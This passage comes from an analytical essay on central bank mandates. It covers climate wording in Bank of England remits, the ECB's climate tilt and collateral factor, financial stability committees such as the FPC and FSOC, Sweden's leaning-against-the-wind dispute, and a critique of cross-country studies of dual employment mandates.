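Sunak (2021), in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC)*, wrote that the government wanted growth "consistent with the transition to a net zero economy". Financial Reporter's *Bank of England instructed to align monetary policy with net zero target* quotes another passage, which included the move to a "resilient net zero economy" in the government's plans for structural reform. Later that month, according to HM Treasury's *Climate considerations now fully embedded across UK principal financial regulators*, Sunak gave similar instructions to the country's other main financial regulators.

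The Bank of England replied on the day it received its remit. In its *MPC Remit statement and letter and FPC Remit letter* (2021), it promised to adjust its purchases of company bonds for the climate impact of the issuers, and aimed to start by the last quarter of 2021. It went on to do so. Company bonds made up about £20 billion of the £895 billion of bonds it bought in total.

The wording has changed with almost every Chancellor since. Hunt (2023), in *Monetary Policy Remit*, removed the environment from the government's main objective and kept net zero only at the end of a list of supply-side reforms, after energy security. When Labour took office in 2024, CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, asked the new Chancellor, Reeves, to strengthen the language for all three of the Bank's policy committees and to request a new transition plan from the Bank. That November,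 Reeves included the transition to a "climate resilient, nature positive and net zero economy" in the government's strategy and mentioned net zero again in connection with financial services. But the main objective was now growth alone, so climate was less prominent in the remit than it had been under Sunak.

John Healey's October 2026 remit for the Bank's Financial Policy Committee repeats Reeves's climate wording. The MPC's remit of the same date probably describes the same policy, since the government has only one. Climate has become less prominent in the accompanying letters, though. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025) named climate change and the net zero transition among the challenges facing the financial system, while Healey's letter a year later discusses geopolitics and artificial intelligence but not climate.

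George Osborne, a former Chancellor, told the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee that ministers need not add all their priorities to the Bank of England's remit letters and "turn these letters into Christmas trees". In 2023 the committee recommended cutting the letters back.

The wording now has little practical effect on monetary policy, because the Bank no longer has company bonds to tilt. The MPC decided in February 2022 to sell them because inflation was rising and it wanted to withdraw its support for the economy. By April 2026 the Bank's remaining £524.9 billion of purchases were all government bonds, according to HM Treasury's *Asset Purchase Facility* (2026). The 2023 and 2024 remits show what Chancellors would expect if the MPC bought company bonds again. It has to agree with the government how to account for any tools that affect which borrowers get credit. That puts the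 distributional choice at least partly in front of a minister, which is what critics of the ECB want.

### The ECB's plan and its tilt

In July 2021 the ECB chose to do more about climate change, committing to build it into its economic models and to review its rules for company bonds and collateral. It reasoned that climate change affects price stability and that the treaty requires it to support EU policies. A year later it announced that it would buy more bonds from companies with better climate scores, and it began doing so in October 2022. It based the scores on companies' past emissions, their targets for cutting them and the quality of their disclosures.

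By then the ECB held more than €300 billion of company bonds and was no longer adding to the total, so it tilted only the money it got back when old bonds matured. In the earlier example, suppose the bank already holds €100 billion of bonds, 60 percent of them from heavy emitters. Each year it replaces €10 billion of them, buying 40 percent of the new bonds from heavy emitters. After a year, the share from heavy emitters has fallen only to 58 percent.

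The ECB's climate tilt did not last many years, because the bank stopped reinvesting under its main purchase programme in July 2023 and under its pandemic programme at the end of 2024. Since then it has had no company bond purchases to tilt, and its holdings are shrinking as the bonds mature. The tilt ended because inflation had risen, not because anyone decided it was wrong, which supports the critics' point that it was never a dependable instrument for climate policy.

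The collateral rules should last longer, because commercial banks borrow from the ECB in good times and bad. When a commercial bank pledges a bond worth €100, the ECB might lend it €85, to protect itself if the price falls before it can sell. In 2022 the ECB planned to limit how much collateral each bank could pledge from companies with high emissions. In July 2025 it announced a different measure, a "climate factor" to reduce the value it assigns to some company bonds from the second half of 2026. If the factor took €2 off the bond in this example, the commercial bank could borrow €83 against it and would have slightly less reason to hold it.

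The ECB presented the climate factor as protection against its own losses if a sudden change in climate policy or technology lowers the value of these bonds. A central bank with price stability as its only goal could adopt the same measure, since any lender can insist on good security. This makes the climate factor easier to defend against the charge of mission creep than the tilt was, as long as the reductions reflect likely losses and not a wish to punish emitters.

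### The Fed's refusal

Before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, central banks almost entirely ignored climate change, according to van 't Klooster. Afterwards the Bank of England, the Banque de France and other mostly European central banks founded the Network for Greening the Financial System, where they share research on climate risk. The Fed stayed out during Donald Trump's first term, then announced a few days after Joe Biden won the 2020 election that it would join.

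Fed chair Jerome Powell said in January 2023 that the Fed would not become a "climate policymaker". He argued that it would be wrong for the Fed to use interest rates or supervision to promote a greener economy unless Congress passed a law telling it to. The Fed did accept a narrow duty to make sure that banks understood their climate risks, and in October 2023 it and two other regulators issued principles on the subject for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Lastra would set a similar limit on central banks.

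The Fed has since retreated from that position too. On 17 January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office, it left the network, saying the network's work had spread to matters outside the Fed's legal mandate. In October 2025 the three regulators withdrew their principles for large banks, saying their ordinary safety rules already covered the risks.

Congress did not change the Fed's mandate in these five years, yet the Fed joined the network and later left it, each time within weeks of a change of president. Van 't Klooster cites the joining as a sign that central banks tend to follow their governments, which would ease the tension between independence and democracy but may not be enough to make their decisions legitimate. Lastra's supporters can take the same dates as evidence that climate work draws central banks into party politics. Both readings fit, and under either one, legislators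 who want a central bank to act on climate, or to leave it alone, should say so in law.

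## Financial stability and the committees created for it after 2008

Central bankers had a bigger argument about banks a decade before they argued about climate. In the years before 2007, inflation in most rich countries was low and steady, so central banks were doing well by the standard in their mandates. Meanwhile, households and banks were borrowing heavily against rising house prices. When house prices fell, governments had to rescue large banks, and many countries had their worst recession since the 1930s.

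Many critics blamed mandates that covered only inflation for the 2008 crisis. A central bank that targets only consumer prices has no reason to raise its rate during a credit boom if inflation is on target, and a low rate feeds the boom. A narrow goal can also affect which jobs a central bank keeps. When Gordon Brown gave the Bank of England control of Bank Rate in 1997, he moved the supervision of commercial banks to a new agency. Ten years later the mortgage lender Northern Rock ran short of cash, and the Bank, the agency and the Treasury were slow to agree on who should do what.

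This explanation does not fit the United States. The Fed had two main goals in law and supervised big banks itself, yet the crisis began with American mortgages. A better explanation is that in most countries nobody was responsible for the financial system as a whole. Supervisors checked banks one at a time, so a bank could look safe on paper even when all its rivals were lending against the same kind of house.

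Governments and central banks responded in three ways. Some left the central bank's mandate alone and asked supervisors to do better, because the inflation target had worked and an interest rate is a crude tool against reckless lending. Others let the central bank respond to fast-growing debt by keeping its rate somewhat higher than inflation and jobs required, which economists call leaning against the wind. Its supporters point out that a higher rate affects every lender, including unsupervised ones. Most governments set up a new body, usually a committee of officials from several agencies, to oversee macroprudential policy, meaning rules that protect the financial system as a whole. If the body has its own instruments, this approach also satisfies Tinbergen's rule.

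### Sweden leans against household debt

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, provides the best-known case of leaning against the wind. Swedish law gave it the goal of price stability and the task of promoting a safe and efficient payment system, but did not mention household debt. Household debt had almost doubled since the mid-1990s, to about 170 percent of disposable income, and the Riksbank's board cited it as one reason for tighter policy. The board raised the main rate from 0.25 to 2 percent between July 2010 and July 2011. Inflation later fell close to zero, against a target of 2 percent.

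Lars Svensson, who had reviewed New Zealand's central bank in 2001, sat on the Riksbank's board until May 2013 and voted for lower rates. In *Why Leaning Against the Wind Is the Wrong Monetary Policy for Sweden* (2014), he used the Riksbank's own model to estimate that if the rate had stayed at 0.25 percent, inflation would have remained close to target and unemployment might have been about 1.2 percentage points lower.

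Svensson also worked out, mostly from the Riksbank's own estimates, what Sweden gained from a rate one point higher for a year:

1. Unemployment is about 0.5 points higher over the next few years. This is the cost.
2. After five years, household debt is 0.25 percent lower in real terms (after allowing for inflation).
3. International evidence suggests that 5 percent less real debt lowers the chance of a crisis by 0.4 points. A reduction of 0.25 percent therefore lowers it by 0.02 points. If crises come every 25 years on average, they would now come every 25 years and six weeks.
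4. A crisis would add about 5 points to unemployment, so the lower chance of one is worth 0.001 points of unemployment.
5. Lower debt also makes a crisis slightly milder. Even if the chance of a crisis is as high as 10 percent, this is worth only another 0.0009 points.

The benefit is 0.0019 points of unemployment, about 0.4 percent of the cost. The calculation probably understates the benefit, because the lower risk and the unemployment after a crisis may both last for several years. But a benefit fifty times as large would still be only a fifth of the cost.

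Higher rates may even have made the debt problem worse. Svensson assumed that Swedes renew their mortgages about every seven years, so only a seventh of the debt adjusts in a given year, while prices and incomes respond sooner. He estimated that household debt would have been about 170 percent of income with the lower rate, rather than the actual figure of about 173 percent. In his example, a loan of 1 million kronor taken out in November 2011 would have fallen in real value to about 950,000 kronor by May 2014 if inflation had been 2 percent. Because inflation was near zero, the borrower still owed almost the full amount in real terms.

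Jansson (2014), a speech by the deputy governor Per Jansson titled *Swedish monetary policy after the financial crisis*, argued that the board had raised rates mainly because the economy was recovering, as most outside forecasters also expected it to, and that household debt was a relatively minor consideration. In July 2011 Svensson himself had wanted a rate that rose more slowly than the majority's but still reached 3.8 percent by mid-2014. Jansson also thought that keeping the rate at 0.25 percent for five years would have been dangerous. Lending to households was growing by almost 10 percent a year when the increases began, and economic models do not capture well how long periods of low rates change people's expectations and appetite for risk. The government also did not settle who was responsible for macroprudential policy until August 2013.

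Jansson argues convincingly that the Riksbank leaned against the wind less than Svensson claims. Much of the 1.2 points of unemployment came from a forecast that nearly everyone got wrong, so Svensson should not attribute all of it to the policy. But Jansson's argument does not justify the policy, because leaning less reduces the benefit as well as the harm. Ekholm (2014), another member of the Riksbank's board, thought the policy had contributed a lot to low inflation and had done little about household debt. Svensson's wider attack on the Riksbank is more open to challenge. He had estimated that its policy put an average of 38,000 more people out of work each year between 1997 and 2011. Andersson and Jonung (2014), in *The Return of the Original Phillips curve?*, call the estimate misleading because it assumes that people always expect inflation of 2 percent.

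The dispute also showed a problem with using one interest rate to pursue two goals. Jansson said that board members could not split a quarter-point rise into a part meant for inflation and a part meant for debt, and that each of the six probably saw the balance differently. Anyone judging the Riksbank on either goal therefore had to guess how much of its policy was aimed at that goal.

### Britain's Financial Policy Committee

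Parliament gave Britain's new Financial Policy Committee (FPC) its legal powers in 2013 and placed it inside the Bank of England. The governor chairs it. The other members are four deputy governors, another senior Bank official, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets), five outside experts and a Treasury official who cannot vote.

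Like the MPC, the FPC has ranked goals. It must first help the Bank "protect and enhance the stability of the financial system" and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment. Unlike the MPC, the FPC also faces a limit under section 9C of the Act, which gives it no authority to act in a way that it thinks would significantly damage the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth in the medium or long term. This limit would be hard to enforce because the members themselves judge whether they have reached it, but a minister who wants looser rules can cite it.

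The committee's powers are strong by international standards. It can order the two main regulators to change how much capital banks hold or to limit mortgages that are large relative to the house's value or the borrower's income. It can also make recommendations, and the regulators must either follow them or publicly explain why they haven't.

The FPC also sets the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. For a bank with £100 billion of loans, adjusted for risk, a 2 percent buffer means an extra £2 billion of capital. In a crisis the committee can cut the buffer to zero, and the bank can then lose £2 billion without having to stop lending to protect its capital. The FPC cut the buffer from 1 percent to zero in March 2020,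 at the start of the pandemic.

The Chancellor writes to the FPC every year, as to the MPC, but has less control over its main goal. The Treasury can define price stability as 2 percent inflation. For financial stability, the Chancellor can only recommend what the committee should treat as relevant, and no Chancellor has defined financial stability numerically. In HM Treasury's current remit, the purpose of stability is to avoid serious interruptions to payments, lending and insurance against risk.

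A missed inflation target triggers an open letter, but nothing comparable exists for financial stability. The FPC publishes a report on risks twice a year and has to explain how it uses its main powers. The governor discusses the report with the Chancellor. The *Meeting minutes* (2026) for their discussion on 26 February 2026 came out only on 16 July, and mostly summarise what the FPC had already published.

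### The pressure to count growth

Since 2025, Chancellors have pushed the FPC's secondary goal harder. In November 2025 Rachel Reeves told the committee that the UK must "regulate for risk and for growth", and welcomed its review of how much capital banks need. The FPC, which had already made it easier for lenders to offer large mortgages, replied in a letter that its main contribution to growth was a stable financial system (Bank of England, 2025). In October 2026 John Healey told the FPC to deliver its capital reforms as quickly as possible and said he expected further proposals in the next stage.

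The FPC finished the review on 26 November 2026. It proposed requiring major banks to hold less Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind. The cut would be about half a percentage point of their risk-adjusted assets, or £500 million for the bank in the example above. This would bring requirements into line with the FPC's benchmark of about 13 percent, which it had lowered from about 14 percent the year before. According to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), the Bank warned that cutting much further would put stability and growth at risk.

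On the same day, the FPC said in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that several weaknesses had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time. Its reasons included government debt, high energy prices and the complicated borrowing behind investment in artificial intelligence. The two announcements are compatible, since banks may have been holding more capital than they needed. But outsiders have no measure of financial stability that would let them check whether the committee gave some of it up to please the Chancellor.

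In the United States, the government is changing what financial stability means. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010 to identify risks to the financial system and respond to emerging threats. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its other members include the heads of the federal financial regulators. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Financial stability council to focus on regulatory burden, economic security* (2025), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pointed out in December 2025 that the law does not define financial stability, and said that the council would now also examine whether regulation weakens growth. Christina Skinner, who had written with Lastra against using monetary policy for environmental goals, was by then the Treasury official in charge of the council's work. She had presented a plan that included a "pro-growth agenda", according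 to the council's minutes (FSOC, 2025).

The council's strongest power is to designate a large financial company that is not a bank, such as an insurer, as a risk to the system, which puts the company under the Fed's supervision. In March 2026 the council proposed new guidance on designations, set out in the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. The council would look first at risky activities across the market, give a company time to fix problems, and designate it only if the expected benefits justified the costs. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the council would also, for the first time, consider obstacles to growth when it identifies risks to stability. In July the council was still working on a final version.

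The proposal would restrict a power the council had already stopped using. It has designated no company in more than a decade, and the last companies came off its list early in Donald Trump's first term, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. Government auditors found in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council told the auditors that it had had no companies to consider. They accepted this and suggested changing the charter.

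### Committees that mostly talk

The European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU also created in 2010, has a wider territory and even weaker powers.

| | Financial Policy Committee (UK) | Financial Stability Oversight Council (US) | European Systemic Risk Board (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Governor of the Bank of England | Treasury Secretary | President of the ECB |
| Other members | Bank officials, a regulator, outside experts, a non-voting Treasury official | Federal and state regulators, an insurance expert | National central bank governors, EU supervisors, the European Commission |
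| Strongest power | Sets a capital buffer and gives orders to regulators | Places individual companies under Fed supervision | Makes recommendations that governments and regulators must follow or explain why not |

Most countries have chosen something closer to the European model. Edge and Liang (2019), in *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks*, studied 58 countries and found that the number with a financial stability committee rose from 11 in 2008 to 47 in 2018. Only three of these committees could change countercyclical rules themselves. Thirteen, including those three, could tell an agency to either act or explain why it had not. The rest could only advise, or existed to help agencies share information.

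Edge and Liang checked whether each committee had a formal basis, a chair, a voting procedure and tools. Twelve had what they needed to act, while 23 lacked at least two of these features. A strong central bank could make up for a weak committee, but they found no sign that central banks had stronger powers where committees were weak. They conclude that about half the countries had no arrangement that could reliably act in time.

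Finance ministries sit on nearly all these committees and chair them more often than central banks do. Edge and Liang think that governments wanted political legitimacy and were wary of giving more power to central banks that were already independent. That wariness is reasonable, because limits on mortgages affect who can buy a house. Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, argued in 2010 that setting interest rates and regulating credit together puts too much power in unelected hands. The objection to giving ministers this power is that they may put off stopping a credit boom before an election, because booms come with high employment and happy homeowners.

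Economic models that Edge and Liang cite suggest that a central bank in charge of both inflation and debt may let debt grow too large and then use inflation to shrink it. Ed Balls, a former British minister, and his co-authors proposed in 2018 that a committee chaired by the finance ministry should decide how much financial stability to aim for, and that the central bank should use its tools to deliver it. Their proposal applies Debelle and Fischer's distinction between goal and instrument independence to financial stability, a goal that is much harder to state than price stability.

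### Why ten quiet years prove little

Inflation figures come out monthly, so a central bank with an inflation target gets 120 readings in ten years. In the same period a country might have one banking crisis, or none. Carolyn Wilkins, an outside member of the FPC speaking for herself, said in a May 2026 talk, *Central Bank Independence*, that the aims of monetary policy are clear and more or less measurable, while those of financial stability are "multiple and probabilistic". Success in maintaining financial stability often means that something did not happen.

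If the chance of a crisis in any year is *p*, and each year is independent of the others, then

chance of *n* years without a crisis = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose that a careless committee leaves a 5 percent chance of a crisis each year and a good one cuts it to 2 percent. The table also includes 4 percent because the historical average that Svensson uses is just under that. Its last column shows how long a committee must go without a crisis before a given level of risk can be ruled out with 95 percent confidence, meaning that a committee with that risk would have had less than a one in twenty chance of avoiding a crisis for so long.

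| Yearly chance of a crisis | Chance of ten quiet years | Quiet years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 60 percent | 59 |
| 4 percent | 66 percent | 74 |
| 2 percent | 82 percent | 149 |

The careless committee will probably get through ten years without a crisis. If a committee is initially equally likely to be careless or good, a decade without a crisis raises the chance that it is good to only 58 percent. A crisis is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead, because the good committee has an 18 percent chance of at least one in ten years.

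The real position is probably worse, because the years are not independent. Bankers and regulators are careful for a while after a crisis and grow careless during a long calm, so a quiet decade can mean risk is building up. Pooling the records of the 47 countries with committees does not help much either, because crises spread across borders, and the one that began in 2007 hit many countries at once.

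If a financial stability committee limits mortgages, some families can't buy a house this year, and they know whom to blame. If it does nothing, losses may take years to appear, and its members may have left by then. Wilkins thinks supervisors need independence because this difference makes officials more likely to put off dealing with problems.

### Other things to measure

A regulator that cannot measure financial stability by counting crises can instead estimate how well banks would survive one. In a stress test, it imagines a severe recession, estimates how much each bank would lose, and checks whether the bank would still have enough capital. For example, a bank with capital of 13 percent that would lose 5 points would end up at 8 percent, which the regulator can compare with the minimum. Stress tests produce a number for each bank every year, even when there is no crisis.

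The weakness of stress tests is that the regulator designs them, and a milder hypothetical recession improves the results without making any bank safer. On 30 September 2026 Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the Fed's board had voted 6 to 1 to average each bank's results over two years and to invite comments on its scenarios and models every year. Comments may expose bad assumptions, but they also give banks a regular chance to argue for an easier test. Averaging makes requirements steadier, but if a bank's estimated losses jump from 2 points to 6, the average is 4, so its requirement reflects only half the change in the first year. In June Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could bring a credit "sugar high" (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Barr*).

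Growth-at-risk is an estimate of how bad growth across the whole economy could plausibly be over the next year or more, given current credit and market conditions. If growth-at-risk at the 5 percent level is −3, there is a one in twenty chance that output will shrink by more than 3 percent. A committee could aim to bring that to −2, and a minister could set the figure in a remit, much like an inflation target. Recessions are more common than banking crises, so economists have more data for the estimate.

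But the figure comes from a model, and the same arithmetic as before makes the model hard to test. Even if the model correctly puts the chance of such a bad result at 5 percent a year, there is a 36 percent chance that none will occur in twenty years. A pandemic can also cause a deep recession that has nothing to do with how the committee treated banks.

Simpler indicators, such as household debt relative to income, are easier to check, and the Treasury has asked the FPC to keep developing the indicators it publishes. The Swedish dispute shows why none of them should become a target. The Riksbank worried about household debt of 170 percent of income, while Svensson pointed out that households also owned assets worth about 600 percent of income. A debt ratio can rise because incomes have fallen short, which tighter policy makes more likely.

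Without a good measure of results, governments tend to ask committees to estimate costs and benefits before acting. In its 2025 remit the Treasury asked the FPC for numbers wherever practicable, including the cost to businesses. The American proposal would require such an estimate before a company could be designated. The benefits are harder to estimate than the costs. Suppose that supervision would cost an insurer $300 million a year and that a financial crisis would cost the country $3 trillion. Designating the insurer is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by more than 0.01 percentage points. The insurer's accountants can document the $300 million, but no historical record is long enough to show whether the risk has fallen by that much.

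## Do broader mandates bring higher inflation or more jobs?

Inflation and unemployment are much easier to measure than financial crises. Nearly every country publishes figures for both, and many have changed their central bank's goals since the 1980s, so any large effect of mandates ought to show up in the statistics. Defenders of a narrow mandate expect an employment goal to raise inflation without any lasting gain in jobs, while defenders of a broad mandate expect it to make slumps milder with little extra inflation, and each side can cite a large statistical study.

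### An employment goal in 176 countries

The study that favours a narrow mandate is *Balancing Act or Policy Pitfall* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2025). It covers the legal mandates of central banks in 176 countries between 1985 and 2023, and calls a mandate dual if the law mentioned both price stability and employment. Dual mandates are rare. Fewer than five countries had one in 2000 and nearly 15 did in 2023. Under dual mandates, median inflation was about 6 percent and median unemployment about 7 percent. Under mandates with a price goal but no employment goal, they were about 3 and 6 percent.

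Countries don't adopt dual mandates at random, so these raw figures prove little. Garriga and Rodriguez reweighted the countries without a dual mandate until they resembled the adopters in past inflation, income, trade, central bank independence and exchange rate policy. For example, if half of the adopters tie their currency to another one but only a quarter of the other countries do, counting each tied country in the second group three times gives both groups the same share of tied currencies.

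Garriga and Rodriguez then compared countries that changed their mandate with countries that did not, over the same years. Suppose inflation goes from 4 to 6 percent in a country that adopts a dual mandate, and from 4 to 5 percent in similar countries that don't. They would attribute the difference between 5 and 6 percent to the mandate. Because they work in logarithms, they would record it as inflation a fifth higher than it would otherwise have been.

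Their other main method, synthetic control, compares each adopter with a weighted average of other countries, with the weights chosen to match the adopter's inflation before the change. They applied it to five countries that, by their count, adopted a dual mandate and kept it: Argentina, Brazil, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

| Method | Extra inflation under a dual mandate | Unemployment |
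|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regressions | No significant effect in most versions | Not estimated |
| Countries that switched against those that did not | 7.6 points on average, and between 2.7 and 18.1 depending on the year | 0.4 points lower on average, which could be chance |
| Synthetic control, five countries | 3.5 to 4 points | No clear pattern |

Unemployment fell by 1.5 to 2 percentage points in the second and third years after a country adopted a dual mandate, then returned to where it would have been without the change. Few supporters of a dual mandate would claim a larger or longer-lasting effect. In a workforce of 3 million, it means 45,000 to 60,000 fewer people out of work in each of those two years.

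The finding of no lasting gain is also weaker than it sounds. Garriga and Rodriguez concede that they had trouble building a believable comparison for unemployment with synthetic control, so their results can't rule out an effect. Average unemployment is also a poor measure of what an employment goal is meant to achieve. A country where unemployment alternates between 3 and 7 percent has the same average as one where it stays at 5, but many more people lose their jobs in the first country's bad years.

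### Argentina and four others

The estimate of 7.6 percentage points depends on the starting inflation rate. The average effect is about 0.9 in logarithms, which means that a dual mandate multiplies inflation by about 2.5. Garriga and Rodriguez apply this to the median inflation rate in their sample, 5.2 percent, and get almost 13 percent. In a country with 2 percent inflation, the same effect would add only about 3 points.

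Even a 2.5-fold increase is hard to believe for Britain, which they count as having a dual mandate. British inflation has averaged 2.5 percent since the Bank of England became independent, so without the Bank's secondary objective it would have averaged 1 percent, about half the target. The estimate is an average, so the effect could be smaller in Britain, but it would then have to be larger in other countries that adopted dual mandates.

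Argentina is the obvious candidate. It added employment to its central bank's goals in 2012, in a law that also let the bank lend more to the government. Inflation was already high, and it passed 200 percent at the end of 2023, after years in which the bank had created money to cover budget deficits. Using logarithms reduces the influence of such extreme figures, but an average over five countries can still depend heavily on one of them. Suppose a dual mandate had no effect in four countries, while the fifth had inflation of 200 percent when it would otherwise have had 10. That is twenty times as much, or a difference of 3.0 in logarithms, which averages 0.6 over the five countries, close to the synthetic control estimate of about 0.65. If inflation in the fifth country were 40 percent, the average would still be 0.28, more than two-fifths of the estimate.

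Garriga and Rodriguez report two robustness checks, which both test for effects before the mandates changed. Neither reruns the estimate without Argentina. The timing also suggests that the effects come from Argentina, because the largest ones appear seven to ten years after adoption. New Zealand had its dual mandate for only about five years, and Britain's inflation was mostly close to target in its seventh to tenth years, 2005 to 2008.

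The figure of 3.5 to 4 points is uncertain. In a footnote, Garriga and Rodriguez convert the same average into 4.8 points. Their yearly estimates range from 0.5 to 0.8 in logarithms, or 3.4 to 6.4 points by their conversion.

In an appendix, Garriga and Rodriguez report ordinary regressions that compare each country with its own record and allow for changes that affected the whole world. Most versions find no significant effect, although one way of calculating the margin of error makes it significant. But the main estimate from these regressions is so imprecise that it is compatible with inflation being a quarter lower or almost three times as high in the first year. Garriga and Rodriguez also have good reason to distrust the regressions, because they compare later adopters with countries that already have a dual mandate. The regressions are therefore weak evidence against an effect, but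 they show how much the result depends on the method.

Their definition of a dual mandate is also a problem, because more than a quarter of the yearly observations they class as dual come from laws that rank price stability first, as Britain's does. The estimates therefore don't show whether two equal goals do worse than a ranked pair, which a legislator choosing between the American and British designs would want to know. They also treat New Zealand as a lasting adopter of a dual mandate, although it dropped its employment goal in December 2023, within the period they studied.

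### A formula with the sign reversed

Garriga and Rodriguez explain their result with a model in which a dual mandate is assumed to make the bank put more weight on output, so it allows more inflation after a supply shock. They set λ, the weight on output, at 0.048 for a bank without a dual mandate and 1.042 for a bank with one. Both values come from Debortoli and colleagues, whose 1.042 was the best weight for households, not a measurement of how banks with dual mandates behave.

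As printed, the formula gives the opposite of what Garriga and Rodriguez claim:

inflation = shock / (1 + λ × κ / σ)

Here κ is the effect of output on inflation, as in the discussion of the Fed, and σ is the effect of interest rates on output. A higher λ increases the denominator and so lowers inflation. The table uses a shock of 4 points, a κ of 0.5 and a σ of 1, and compares the result with that of the standard formula from the discussion of the Fed.

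| λ | Inflation above target, formula as printed | Inflation above target, standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| 1.042 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

This is probably an algebra error. Solving the condition in Garriga and Rodriguez's footnote gives a response that rises with λ, as it should. The later version of the formula that they use for the long run has the same error.

Correcting the slip fixes their account of what happens after a shock, but not their claim about average inflation. If one shock adds 4 points to inflation and a later one takes 4 points off, a bank with a λ of 1.042 lets inflation run 3.2 points above target and then 3.2 points below. A bank with a λ of 0.048 misses by 0.6 points each way. Both banks hit the target on average. A run of shocks in one direction can raise the average for a few years, and the study's data end just after such a run. But that would not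 explain an effect that lasts for decades.

In the standard model, average inflation rises only if the bank also aims for more output than the economy can sustain. Suppose it tries to keep this cost as low as possible:

cost = (inflation gap)² + λ × (output gap − *k*)²

where *k* is how far above its sustainable level the bank would like output to be. People come to expect the extra inflation, as in Barro and Gordon's model, so output ends up no higher on average, and

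average inflation gap = λ × *k* / κ

If *k* is 1 percent and κ is 0.5, inflation averages 0.1 points above target when λ is 0.048 and 2.1 points above when λ is 1.042. To produce the extra 7.6 points that Garriga and Rodriguez estimate, *k* would have to be almost 4 percent. Few independent central bankers would admit to wanting that, though a government might. If a government adds an employment goal because it wants a boom, and can pressure the bank to provide one, inflation will rise, and the law's wording will be only part of the cause.

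### Mandates in a banking crisis

Hansen (2022), in *The Economic Consequences of Banking Crises*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after studying banking crises with data for up to 142 countries from 1970 to 2012. In these crises, unemployment rose more, and credit and share prices fell further, where the central bank was highly independent. The damage was smaller where the bank was independent but its law did not rank inflation first, an arrangement Hansen calls an employment mandate. Banks with this mandate also kept inflation-adjusted interest rates lower, which is consistent with a stronger response to the crisis. Their countries did not have higher inflation.

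Hansen thinks that central bankers guard the public's trust in their control of inflation too closely, and that a legal mandate to put low inflation first makes them slow to cut rates when banks are failing. In Hansen's view, they would keep inflation low without the mandate, because they all learned from the 1970s how hard that trust is to win back. Most economists would have expected independence to help in a crisis, since the public trusts an independent central bank to control inflation and the bank can therefore cut rates without raising fears of higher prices.

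His examples come from the crisis that began in 2007. The European Central Bank raised interest rates after the Fed had started cutting them, and began its own cuts only after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. It raised rates again during the European debt crisis. The Fed did better, but its chair, Ben Bernanke, called its October 2007 cut "a very, very close call" because of worries about inflation. The Fed already had a legal employment goal, so such a goal evidently does not remove the caution that Hansen describes.

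The usual indexes of central bank independence give a higher score to a bank whose law puts inflation first, so older studies that linked independence with low inflation were partly measuring the mandate. Hansen's study corrects this by separating independence from the mandate, and Garriga and Rodriguez also take the mandate out of their index.

Another limit of his evidence is that banking crises are more likely in some countries than others. He allowed for this by giving more weight to cases that his other data would not have predicted, and by using an instrumental variable, a statistical technique for separating cause from coincidence. Neither method can fully solve the problem. His data also stop in 2012, before most of today's dual mandates and before the inflation of the 2020s. Inflation was low in most of the world in the two decades before 2012, so an employment goal was less likely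 to do harm then.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they sort countries differently. Garriga and Rodriguez count Britain as having a dual mandate, but Hansen's definition would put it with the banks that rank inflation first. Argentina changed its law in the last year of Hansen's data, and that change may account for much of Garriga and Rodriguez's result. Hansen also studied the years when an employment goal can help most, while Garriga and Rodriguez averaged over good and bad years.

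### New Zealand adds a goal and takes it away

New Zealand's central bank went from one economic goal to two and back again within five years, under broadly the same inflation target. A new government announced a review of the 1989 Act in November 2017, and an expert panel's report, *Review of the Reserve Bank Act* (Snively, Edey and Karacaoglu, 2018), recommended steps for the Bank to take toward a dual mandate. Parliament then passed the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018, which added the goal of "supporting maximum sustainable employment" from 2019. The same reform moved decisions from the governor to a committee, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

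The pandemic soon put the new law to an extreme test. The Bank cut rates and bought bonds when the pandemic began in 2020, and the economy recovered much faster than the Bank had forecast. Inflation rose above target in mid-2021 and peaked at 7.3 percent, while unemployment fell to an unsustainably low rate of 3.2 percent.

In its 2022 report *In retrospect*, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand concluded that its inflation and employment goals had never been in conflict. Employment was not above its sustainable maximum when inflation looked weak, and it was above that maximum when inflation was strong, so both goals then called for higher interest rates.

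The National Party and its ally ACT had promised before the 2023 election to remove the employment goal, and did so that December. The Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023), which officials wrote in a hurry, reports the Bank's view that the second goal had made no material difference to its decisions. The Treasury itself thought that removing the goal was unlikely to change the general stance of policy, except on the rare occasions when the two goals conflicted. It advised the new government to leave the Act alone and issue a new remit that put price stability first, since frequent changes to the law could make investors doubt the Bank's independence.

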